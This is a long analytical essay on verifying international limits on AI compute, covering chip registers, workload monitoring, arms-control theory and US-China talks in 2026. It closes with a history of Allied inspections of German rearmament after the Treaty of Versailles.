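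An embedded evaluator could notice a dangerous model before anyone deployed it, which neither a power probe nor a bandwidth cap can do. But the evaluator could report only on the models the laboratory made available. MIRI suggests that secure hardware could help confirm that the model under test is the one the laboratory trains or deploys. It also warns that capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so even an honest test could miss something. Of all the methods here, this one reveals the most to the inspector. A government may allow it for an evaluator it trusts but not for a rival, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that every added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

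### Combining the evidence

Since each method has gaps, its supporters want to use several together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes between oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by their names, oversight seems to include embedded evaluators, proof to include re-running a training record, and infrastructure to include network taps and power probes.

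Cryptography may eventually provide much stronger proof. An article in Lawfare explains how it can let one party run agreed code on its private data, show another party the result, and prove that the right code ran on the right data. Shavit judged in 2023 that these techniques were too inefficient for training leading models. The network-tap design includes them as an alternative for when they mature.

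Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to combine methods, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They ask four questions about a party's AI work:

- Did the declared work happen as declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Are there any undeclared data centres or large collections of chips?

Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification, each with some means of answering all four. One layer is security features in the chips, and two use outside equipment, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that parties could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner,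 but their effectiveness is unclear.

Layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each have a 70% chance of detecting some violation, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 97.3%

Imperfect methods are much more useful together than they look separately. An owner who falsifies power readings, for example, would also have to produce a false training record and rely on staff to stay silent. Combining methods may also deter a government that wants to appear compliant from cheating, if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain.

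But the multiplication works only for layers that address the same question. A cheat can choose which of the four questions to exploit, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest answer. Suppose inspectors have a 97% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre and a 30% chance of finding an undeclared one. A careful cheat would build the undeclared one, and the regime's chance of success would be about 30%, even with better power sensors at declared sites.

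The main difficulty with relying on workload verification alone is that snapshots, network taps, power probes and bandwidth caps work only on chips that inspectors can find, and an embedded evaluator sees only one company's declared work. Curtis and Wyckoff summarise Shavit's scheme favourably but add that it may not cover chips sold before it began, and that it can't stop people copying a forbidden model once someone has made it.

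Shavit's scheme also includes capacity monitoring. Its third part is a register of who owns each AI chip, which an international group of governments would compile by monitoring fabs and tracking chips to their buyers. Without the register, inspectors would have no list of chips from which to draw a random sample. Baker and colleagues would also require owners to declare large clusters, and one way they propose to look for undeclared ones is to inspect chips and confirm that nobody has moved them.

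So the reply that layers reinforce one another is convincing for declared chips but much weaker for hidden ones. Monitoring a declared data centre can reveal a hidden one only if inspectors notice that chips are missing. Otherwise, detection depends on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These three layers are less independent than they appear, because a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. A government with excellent intelligence on its rival might still be satisfied without a chip register, and this is the best remaining argument against the claim that capacity monitoring is necessary.

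The layered design also has a minimum scale. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which is roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more with H100s. The draft treaty would ban runs a tenth of that size.

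## The case that states will not accept or act on enough monitoring

Counting chips and checking workloads both require a government to let in a rival's inspectors, and the rival to act on any breach they find. Some scholars and critics of arms control think these are the hard parts, because governments tend to refuse such access and sometimes ignore the breaches they discover. In their view, it matters less whether inspectors look for the forbidden model or for the data centre that could make it.

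Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse monitoring because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles has also learned something about how to attack the base. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle reach the same balance of power for less by agreeing on limits. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but it doesn't explain why states don't dispel that fear by opening their territory.

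### Enough to reassure, and still safe

In their mathematical model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In each period the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the monitor notices it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. The monitor punishes any arming it discovers by ending the deal. The arming state will comply if

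δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where S is the most that the monitor can offer in return for compliance, G is what the state would gain by arming successfully instead of being punished, and δ, a number slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

If we leave out the discount and the cost of arming, the condition becomes τ ≥ λ(G/S − 1)/(1 − λ). Suppose G is three times S and a period lasts a month. If the state has a 5% chance of completing its breakout in any month, the monitor needs about an 11% chance of noticing the attempt each month. If the state's chance is 20%, the monitor needs a 50% chance. A country that would first have to build a fab would need even less monitoring than in the 5% case. A country that already has data centres full of chips could break out much faster,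 so it would have to accept much closer inspection.

But closer inspection also helps the monitor in any later conflict. Past a certain point the monitor would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and the other state, knowing this, shuts the inspectors out. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

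If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would always be a deal that both sides preferred to no deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, the victim of a breach would be no worse off than if it had never signed. A treaty could therefore be worth having even if detection and response came after breakout, too late for verification to stop the breach.

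The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that the monitor always reacts to cheating. It also has only one state that might arm. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two such states, which fits the United States and China better, and find that the main results hold.

The evidence comes from Iraq after 1990, the negotiations between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the country was safe only as long as others didn't know. A government that has fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe would have the same reason to keep inspectors out. The archives show that officials worried about espionage, but it is harder to establish that this worry decided the outcome, because officials who don't want a treaty can easily cite espionage,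 as France once cited war potential.

The model also suggests that it matters what inspectors watch. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Inspectors could check the ban on production at a small number of large reactors and enrichment plants. They would have to visit many military bases to check the ban on weapons, because weapons work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing of ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accordingly put monitors in civilian plants but not on military bases. By the same reasoning, counting chips in data centres would expose a government less than searching for model weights, which could be on a computer in any ministry.

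### Telling uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to examine which technologies make this trade-off worst. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, given what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. The trade-off is worst when distinguishability is low and integration is high, because inspectors then have to inspect more closely and see more secrets when they do.

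Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 cases, including ballistic missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States can accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Agreements almost always fail. |

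They call the last group the "dead zone". It has produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a proper verification system.

Anti-satellite weapons show how this happens. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled the matter, but armed forces and companies had come to depend on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could be an unacceptable risk. The two governments reached agreements on missiles during the same years, so hostility between them can't be the whole explanation.

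Vaynman and Volpe studied only five cases and classified them knowing how the negotiations had ended. They don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone because telling a military system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings, and because AI is spreading through both sectors. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but accept that a response would then come only after the damage.

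This forecast concerns military uses of AI and applies only partly to limits on compute. Vaynman and Volpe left components and means of production out of their list, so they did not classify chips, data centres or fabs. A compute threshold also applies to military and civilian training runs alike, so a monitor has to distinguish forbidden from permitted computing rather than military from civilian use.

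Advanced fabs do fairly well on that test. They are few and very large, and a monitor can count the AI chips leaving a fab without knowing who will use them. But fabs are highly integrated. They supply chips to armed forces and much of the economy, and their manufacturing methods are valuable secrets. This makes them most like warships and aircraft, for which states have managed with restricted inspections. Counting chips as they leave the fab could be one such inspection, because inspectors would not have to see the production line.

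Data centres are harder to classify. A monitor can often find a large one and estimate its size from its power supply and cooling equipment, but can't see from outside what the chips are doing. In 1967 an American official said that his government could often locate nuclear plants without help, but usually couldn't tell what went on inside them without inspection. Nuclear plants have few uses, though, while one data centre may serve shops, scientists and an intelligence agency. A limit on the number of chips is therefore something like a limit on warships, but a limit on how owners use the chips falls in the dead zone.

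Governments may well accept capacity monitoring more readily than workload verification, which is more intrusive. But where owners keep large stocks of chips for permitted work, a monitor needs both. Governments could avoid this by giving up the civilian uses too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easy to check but very costly. Shutting down every AI chip would involve a similar tradeoff.

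### Monitoring data as intelligence

Better sensors and software let a monitor learn more with fewer visits, but Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in War on the Rocks that they can also make the problem worse. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it, without having to stop developing AI. To check the declarations, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. From this it could work out how fast its rival can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

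Even bare certificates of compliance reveal something. Their timing may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps caused by faulty chips may show how reliable a country's hardware is. A rival's analysts can combine these clues with satellite images, job advertisements and purchasing records. They can also keep the data until a better AI system can extract more from it, so a cautious government has to consider what they might infer years later.

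Daley thinks this creates a feedback loop. A government that fears what its rival will infer hands over less data. The rival is then less sure of compliance and demands more access. Better analysis restores some certainty but makes every piece of data more revealing, so the first government becomes even more cautious. Domestic opponents add to the pressure, because they can treat any remaining doubt as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

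He gives the 1963 test-ban talks as an example of how politics sets the standard. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither side based its number on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley describes how the loop could work but doesn't show how strong it is, and it can also run in the opposite direction. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories, and they asked for less access because they feared espionage. According to Coe and Vaynman, this narrower proposal, along with a more relaxed Soviet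 view of inspections, made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible.

The loop should also be weaker for some methods than for others. Analysts can learn much less from a quarterly count of chips than from continuous power readings. A state could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but a capable intelligence service can probably find most of the large centres without one.

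Daley also describes a situation in which no monitoring design would help. If the leading country believes its lead in AI will be lasting and decisive, it has no reason to take part, because warning its rival would weaken that lead.

### Expecting China to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China favours international control of AI because it "intends to cheat", and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They say American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They see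 the same pattern of cheating in Germany's treatment of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet conduct during the Cold War.

They also call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. They say the competition is over chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They want the United States to go as fast as it can and to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled people.

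Besides the two historical comparisons, they point to China's record on trade agreements and its conduct in AI. They say that China's DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western models, although this was prohibited. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. These cases give China's rivals reason for caution, but none shows how China would treat a limit on AI that it had agreed to.

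Dodge and Hochberg say the AI model Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, which they edited, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it. That section contains the claim that meaningful verification against an adversary is almost impossible. Claude's involvement doesn't make the claim false, but the section doesn't discuss any of the methods researchers have proposed for monitoring compute.

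Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy of denying chips to China also depends on knowing where chips go. They describe current export controls as leaky and cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the United States and its allies can fix such leaks, they can track chips fairly well, and a treaty monitor could use similar methods. Otherwise, denying chips to China will not work very well either.

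Expecting states to cheat is a reason to want verification. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the arming state cheats whenever it would benefit. Dodge and Hochberg raise a more serious problem, which is that states may not act on the cheating they detect. The Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did not act strongly enough to stop it. A model in which detection automatically leads to punishment can't account for this, and more accurate chip counts or power sensors would not fix a failure to act on known violations.

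### What governments have accepted

Governments have often signed arms control agreements that provide for no oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, and found that nearly 40% had no such provision. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. When the New START treaty expired in February 2026, the American and Russian nuclear arsenals had no formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

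The 40% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because states can verify some agreements that have no oversight provisions. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors, but spies and newspapers could tell when a country was building a battleship. The decline since the 1990s is more worrying for anyone hoping for an AI treaty, though it may not be permanent. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreement between adversaries possible.

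In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same database to study who does the inspecting, across 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The inspectors came from the parties themselves, a body that the treaty created, or an existing organisation. The parties inspected each other 95% of the time in bilateral treaties, while an institution did the inspecting 47.4% of the time in multilateral ones. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, electronic seals and seismic stations, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring by a new international body, which would send inspectors when something looked wrong.

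That ratio should be read with caution because it may rest on only a few cases. The study came out of a two-day workshop and does not report the counts behind the ratio, but they can be partly reconstructed from its other percentages. If every mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, the only whole numbers that fit are 3 institutional mechanisms out of 61 bilateral ones and 18 out of 38 multilateral ones. The ratio therefore compares 21 institutional mechanisms with at most 78 others. If, for example, 7 of the 21 and 3 of the 78 included remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7. One more case among the 78 would reduce it to 6.5.

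States' acceptance of remote equipment may depend on what is monitored rather than on who inspects. International bodies have mostly monitored things like nuclear material and test explosions, which suit cameras and seismometers, while the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missiles. The finding shows that states have accepted permanent remote equipment from international bodies in some fields, but not whether they would accept it in data centres. An agreement between only the United States and China would be bilateral, and bilateral agreements rarely use institutional inspectors.

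Rivals have, however, granted each other intrusive access before. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. These cases are strong evidence that states will accept some serious monitoring, but weaker evidence that they will accept it for AI, because a large data centre has far more uses than a missile factory or nuclear plant.

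Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found practical obstacles. Qualified inspectors may be hard to recruit, because the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Barnard and colleagues had a similar worry about nuclear inspectors in 1946. A right to demand special inspections may also be of little use, because states have tended not to invoke it against violators with powerful allies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual readings from the monitoring network should trigger an inspection without a government having to make an accusation. This might get inspectors to the site sooner, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to the findings.

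### Asking for less

Monitors can reduce the risk of espionage by collecting only the information needed to answer one narrow question. For the INF Treaty, the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but decided that the protection was good enough.

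The sealed clusters proposed for re-running AI work follow the same idea, since they would release only an agreed answer. Daley says such systems need "filterability", which means the inspected party can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks. Whether a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state is still a conjecture. A treaty also can't stop an intelligence agency from combining a harmless answer with information from elsewhere.

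Narrow questions are easier to design for monitoring capacity than for monitoring use. Inspectors can check whether chips are the ones on the list using serial numbers and perhaps a look at the racks. To find out whether those chips trained a forbidden model, they need evidence about the work itself, all of which the sealed cluster has to protect.

A neutral inspector could in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied, but both governments would have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A government that remembers this will want more than an inspector's promise to be neutral.

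Joint technical testing might help if it starts before governments begin to negotiate. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If engineers from both countries had already measured what a method detects and what information it leaks, politicians would find it harder to invent technical objections late in the talks. Daley accepts that twenty years is too long for AI, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. The joint Chinese and Western paper by Shih and colleagues is a small step in that direction.

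### American and Chinese talks in 2026

By November 2026 the US and Chinese governments were holding official talks about AI, but their public statements do not show that the talks covered verifying limits on it. They held their first AI dialogue in September, under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited the United States later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

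On 10 November, about a week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the two countries to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither measure limits what either country may train, build or deploy, so inspectors would have had no limits to verify.

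Sharing test methods could grow into the kind of joint technical work Daley recommends, although it concerns evaluating models rather than counting chips. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a longer version of the report on ChinaTechNews.com. This is close to the situation in which Daley expects even well-designed monitoring to fail, because the leading country thinks it has more to lose from an agreement than from a race.

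## Germany after 1918: factory inspections and rearmament

Allied officers spent much of the 1920s inspecting German barracks and arms factories to enforce the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War. The treaty covered factories as well as weapons, and it gave inspectors more power over factories than a monitor of AI is ever likely to have. Yet by 1936 Germany had openly abandoned the limits on its army and air force and sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region where the treaty allowed none. People often conclude, wrongly, that the Allies destroyed Germany's weapons but left its factories. If they had, the case would be strong evidence that a limit can't hold unless monitors also control productive capacity.

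### Factories in the treaty

As early as April 1915, the British ambassador in Paris and the French foreign minister agreed that Germany should lose all its war plant and weapons factories (Burns and Urquidi, *Disarmament in Perspective*, 1968). In January 1919 Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, proposed controls on Germany's military budget, industrial investment and capacity to produce arms, as well as on its troops and weapons. The final terms left out military spending, according to Tanner's chapter on Versailles in the United Nations study *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992).

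The peace terms limited the German army to 100,000 men, all volunteers, and also covered production. The armaments clauses set out what German industry could do, and the U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material* prints them with notes on how the Allies applied them.

| Article | What Germany had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | Make arms only in factories the Allies had approved, and close every other establishment for making, storing or designing them | Three months |
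| 169 | Surrender surplus weapons, and any special plant for making military equipment that the small army did not need | Two months |
| 170 | Stop importing and exporting arms | None |
| 171 | Stop making and importing poison gas, tanks and armoured cars | None |
| 172 | Tell the Allies how it had made its wartime explosives and poison gases | Three months |

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission checked compliance on land, and similar commissions dealt with ships and aircraft. Article 205, in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let inspectors go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Article 208 required the German government to tell the inspectors where its arms factories were and what they did, and to hand over any documents the inspectors considered necessary. Germany also had to pay for the inspections. Having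 lost the war, it could not bargain for narrower inspections, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union did so in the 1980s.

One weakness was that the commissions had authority only over clauses with a deadline, which Burns and Urquidi report were about half of the military terms. Inspectors could therefore supervise the closing of an arms factory, but it was unclear who should check in later years that nobody was building tanks. In theory, the League of Nations would take over this job.

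### The inspectors' record

Tanner counts 33,381 inspection visits in 39½ months, or about 10,000 a year. That is more than three times the number of verification activities the International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out worldwide each year, although many of the German visits were probably much simpler. About 400 Allied officers and some 1,000 other staff did the work. According to a review of Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament after World War I* (2006), a history based on British and French documents, the military commission had more than 1,200 people at its peak. Britain and France soon dominated it because the other countries lost interest.

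General Morgan, a British member of the commission, thought it was far too small. In *What arms inspections wrought*, the American columnist George Will (2002) says the Allies placed 7,000 factories under supervision. He gives no source, but if the number is right, inspectors could not have averaged five visits to each factory, even if they had gone nowhere else.

The commission watched the most important plants continuously. It stationed eight officers in Essen, home of the arms maker Krupp, to monitor the main factories there. The German government objected that the right to visit frequently did not include a right to stay, but Foch overruled it.

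The inspectors also oversaw the destruction of weapons. Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,383 aircraft by the spring of 1922, according to New York Times figures that Tanner quotes. The State Department's notes give higher totals, including 130,558 machine guns and 15,714 aircraft. But these come from a speech Adolf Hitler made on 16 March 1935, the day he brought back conscription, when he had reason to show how thoroughly Germany had disarmed.

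Hitler's list includes only 2,500 machines from the arms industry. The Allies seem to have taken much less from factories than from the army, partly because they let Germany keep or sell equipment that had civilian uses. By the end of 1922, sales of converted war material had raised 45 million gold marks, which the Allies credited to Germany's reparations.

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. German officials stopped cooperating, and there were few inspections for almost two years. The Allies then held a general inspection to decide whether Germany had finished disarming. Inspectors made more than 2,000 visits over five months and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. The Allies complained that the army still had its General Staff, the central planning body that the treaty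 had abolished, and that Germany was training irregular forces and had not fully disarmed its security police. They also found that Germany had not converted enough of its arms industry to civilian work.

A score of 95% doesn't measure how dangerous the other 5% was, and it covers only sites inspectors visited, all of them in Germany. Still, the inspectors noticed that the conversion of factories was incomplete, and the Allies thought the breaches serious enough to delay withdrawing troops from part of the Rhineland.

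### No opening count and no definition

The inspectors knew roughly how much they had destroyed, but they never knew how much was left because they didn't know how much Germany had at the start. The treaty came into force in January 1920, fourteen months after the fighting stopped, and in the meantime the German army demobilised without supervision. Hundreds of thousands of weapons went to civilians. Germans also smuggled aircraft and military vehicles abroad, according to *The Disarmament School* (Wilkerson, 2009), an undergraduate thesis on lectures the US Army gave its officers in 1944. Germany said it had destroyed many other weapons itself before the inspectors arrived, and nobody could check. Anyone monitoring AI chips would have the same difficulty with chips that owners moved before the first count.

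The treaty also failed to define "war material". Morgan asked whether the term covered field kitchens, lorries, or ingots of gun steel not yet bored into barrels. Factories were even harder to classify. Nitrogen compounds could be made into fertiliser or gunpowder, and General Bingham, who ran the commission's work on armaments, reported that the machinery for sporting rifles and military rifles was "practically the same". His officers had to decide case by case. Will says that German officials passed off flamethrowers as insect-control equipment and range finders as instruments for measuring cloud height.

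Each inspection depended on a German liaison officer. Some of these officers claimed to need permission from above, warned that crowds might attack the visitors, or failed to turn up, which gave the factory manager an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the naval inspectors reported that the destruction of war material had almost stopped again. At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in late 1922. (Tanner puts this in 1924, but Burns and Urquidi cite Bingham's report from 1923.) Bingham called these incidents exceptional and said that the work as a whole had gone smoothly.

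To make up for poor cooperation, the commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped to find, capped at 10,000 marks. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, about one for every three Germans, which is very hard to believe. The German experience suggests that whistleblower programmes for AI could produce more tips than inspectors can use. Such programmes may also be less effective against the most secret work. The German army hid the extent of its dealings with the Soviet Union even from its own government, so few people could have reported them.

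### Weapons work that inspectors missed

Inspectors could close a workshop more easily than stop its engineers from designing tanks. Article 168 covered places that designed weapons, but a design office needs little more than desks and drawings. Because nobody controlled German military spending, the government could also invest heavily in research. The treaty capped the weight of new armoured ships at 10,000 tons but did not limit the size of their guns, so naval designers developed fast, heavily armed "pocket battleships". The treaty did not mention rockets, and the army began developing liquid-fuelled ones in 1930.

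Germany did its most sensitive work in the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty and where Allied inspectors had no right of entry. The two armies began cooperating in 1921. The Soviets wanted German technical knowledge, and the Germans wanted somewhere to test banned weapons and train people to use them. Junkers, a German aircraft company, built planes in the Soviet Union. German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk from about 1924, and from 1926 the cooperation grew to include poison gas and a tank school near Kazan. Tanner dates the agreements on Lipetsk and Kazan earlier, to before the two countries signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922. Germans also tested weapons in Spain and Switzerland, and submarine crews trained in Spain, Finland and the Netherlands.

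These sites gave the German army experience but few weapons. German companies hesitated to invest in Soviet factories, so the later projects made little progress. In the spring of 1931 the army had only ten tanks, all still being tested.

Germany's officers also kept their skills. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, trained his 100,000 men as the core of a much larger force, and the General Staff continued under another name. The American lecturers of 1944 attributed almost every German evasion to the General Staff. They may have overstated its role, since they were preparing officers to occupy Germany and dismantle its army, and blaming a single hidden enemy made the lesson simpler.

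Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of this trained core. Even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer soldiers than France's active army alone, and no heavy weapons. He considers the breaches of the bans on production and testing more serious, because they let German industry keep up with new designs and methods for ships, aircraft, mechanised forces and chemical weapons. But he says it is debatable how much any of the breaches of the 1920s added to German strength in the late 1930s. Burns and Urquidi are also cautious, because no precise record exists of how many illegal weapons Germany made or tested.

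### The end of inspections

In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported, from information leaked by German Social Democrats, that the German army had been making warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and bringing them to Germany. Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, condemned the cooperation in the German parliament on 16 December, and the Soviet government confirmed it. The Allies still withdrew the military commission about six weeks later, as they had already agreed to do.

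The inspectors withdrew on 31 January 1927 according to the State Department, on 1 February according to Tanner, and on 28 February according to some other accounts. Tanner also says that the last Allied troops left the Rhineland, which they had occupied since the war, in January 1926. Only the northern zone was evacuated then, and troops stayed in the rest until 1930, so Allied soldiers remained in Germany for more than three years after the inspectors left.

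The League of Nations could now decide by majority vote to investigate any suspected breach, but nobody asked for an inspection in Germany and the League never carried one out. Burns and Urquidi describe Germany as regulating itself for the next few years.

The German government adopted a secret five-year arms programme in 1928, at a cost of 350 million Reichsmarks, and a larger one in 1932. Hitler took power in January 1933 and spent far more. One scheme for concealed borrowing raised over 12 billion Reichsmarks by 1938, more than thirty times the budget of the 1928 programme. In March 1935, Hitler announced that Germany would no longer obey the treaty's limits on air power. A week later, he announced that it would bring back conscription and more than triple the size of its army. (Tanner puts conscription in 1934.) In June, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect replaced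 the treaty's limits on German warships.

### Why Germany could rearm

The claim that the Allies left the factories is largely wrong about Germany's arms industry but right about its industry in general. Germany kept its steelworks, chemical plants and car factories, and according to Will the car industry became the basis for building tanks. He also reports, again without a source, that in 1924 the Allies thought Germany could be producing arms at wartime levels within a year. By that estimate, Germany's breakout time was about a year, even though inspectors had been closing and converting arms plants since 1920. To make it much longer, the Allies would have had to restrict German heavy industry indefinitely, which would have badly damaged the German economy. That industry was the "war potential" that France wanted the League's disarmament treaty to take into account.

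The controls on factories had some lasting effect. The treaty had allowed only a few companies to make arms, so some of them had a near monopoly in the early 1930s and could charge high prices, which made rearmament more expensive. This is modest evidence that limits on productive capacity can slow a country down even after monitoring ends.

Germany moved production abroad to avoid the inspectors, but the foreign sites were useful mainly for testing, training and design, and they can't explain the size of the German army in 1939. They also show that a monitor with access to every building in one country can miss work that its government arranges in another. An AI treaty would have the same gap if a party could rent or build data centres in a country that had not signed.

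It is more plausible that surviving knowledge mattered, since engineers who had tested a few prototypes could supply designs once funding arrived. Factory inspections are a poor way to control such knowledge. Article 172 made Germany explain its chemical methods to the Allies, but German chemists still knew them. The limits on algorithm research in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would face the same difficulty.

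Allied unwillingness to enforce the treaty was the biggest reason the inspections fell short. In 1921 the Allies jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany disarmed faster, and by the autumn Germany had met most of the terms. France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, but over reparations and without British support, and they lost the German cooperation that the inspectors needed. That year the Allies also changed the commission's voting rule from a majority to unanimity, which gave the British a veto and slowed the commission's work. France wanted inspections to continue to help contain Germany, while Britain wanted to bring Germany back into European politics. Routledge, the publisher of Shuster's book, lists these divisions, and the effectiveness of "united Allied policies backed by sanctions", among the book's main themes.

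By 1926 the Allies were more willing to overlook breaches. Morgan believed they had withdrawn the inspectors in exchange for the Locarno Pact, a set of 1925 agreements meant to improve relations with Germany. André Tardieu, a French diplomat, had predicted something similar in 1919, writing that if inspectors reported violations, Germany would deny them, governments would discuss them, and people who wanted peace would prefer to believe the denial.

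Better factory monitoring would not have changed the Allies' decisions in 1935, because Hitler announced the breaches himself and they still did not stop him. Supporters of capacity controls could reply that a country with less industry would have taken longer to become dangerous, giving its neighbours more time to change their minds. But the inspectors had left six years before Hitler came to power, so the Allies would have needed to keep up both the inspections and the will to act on them for far longer than they did.

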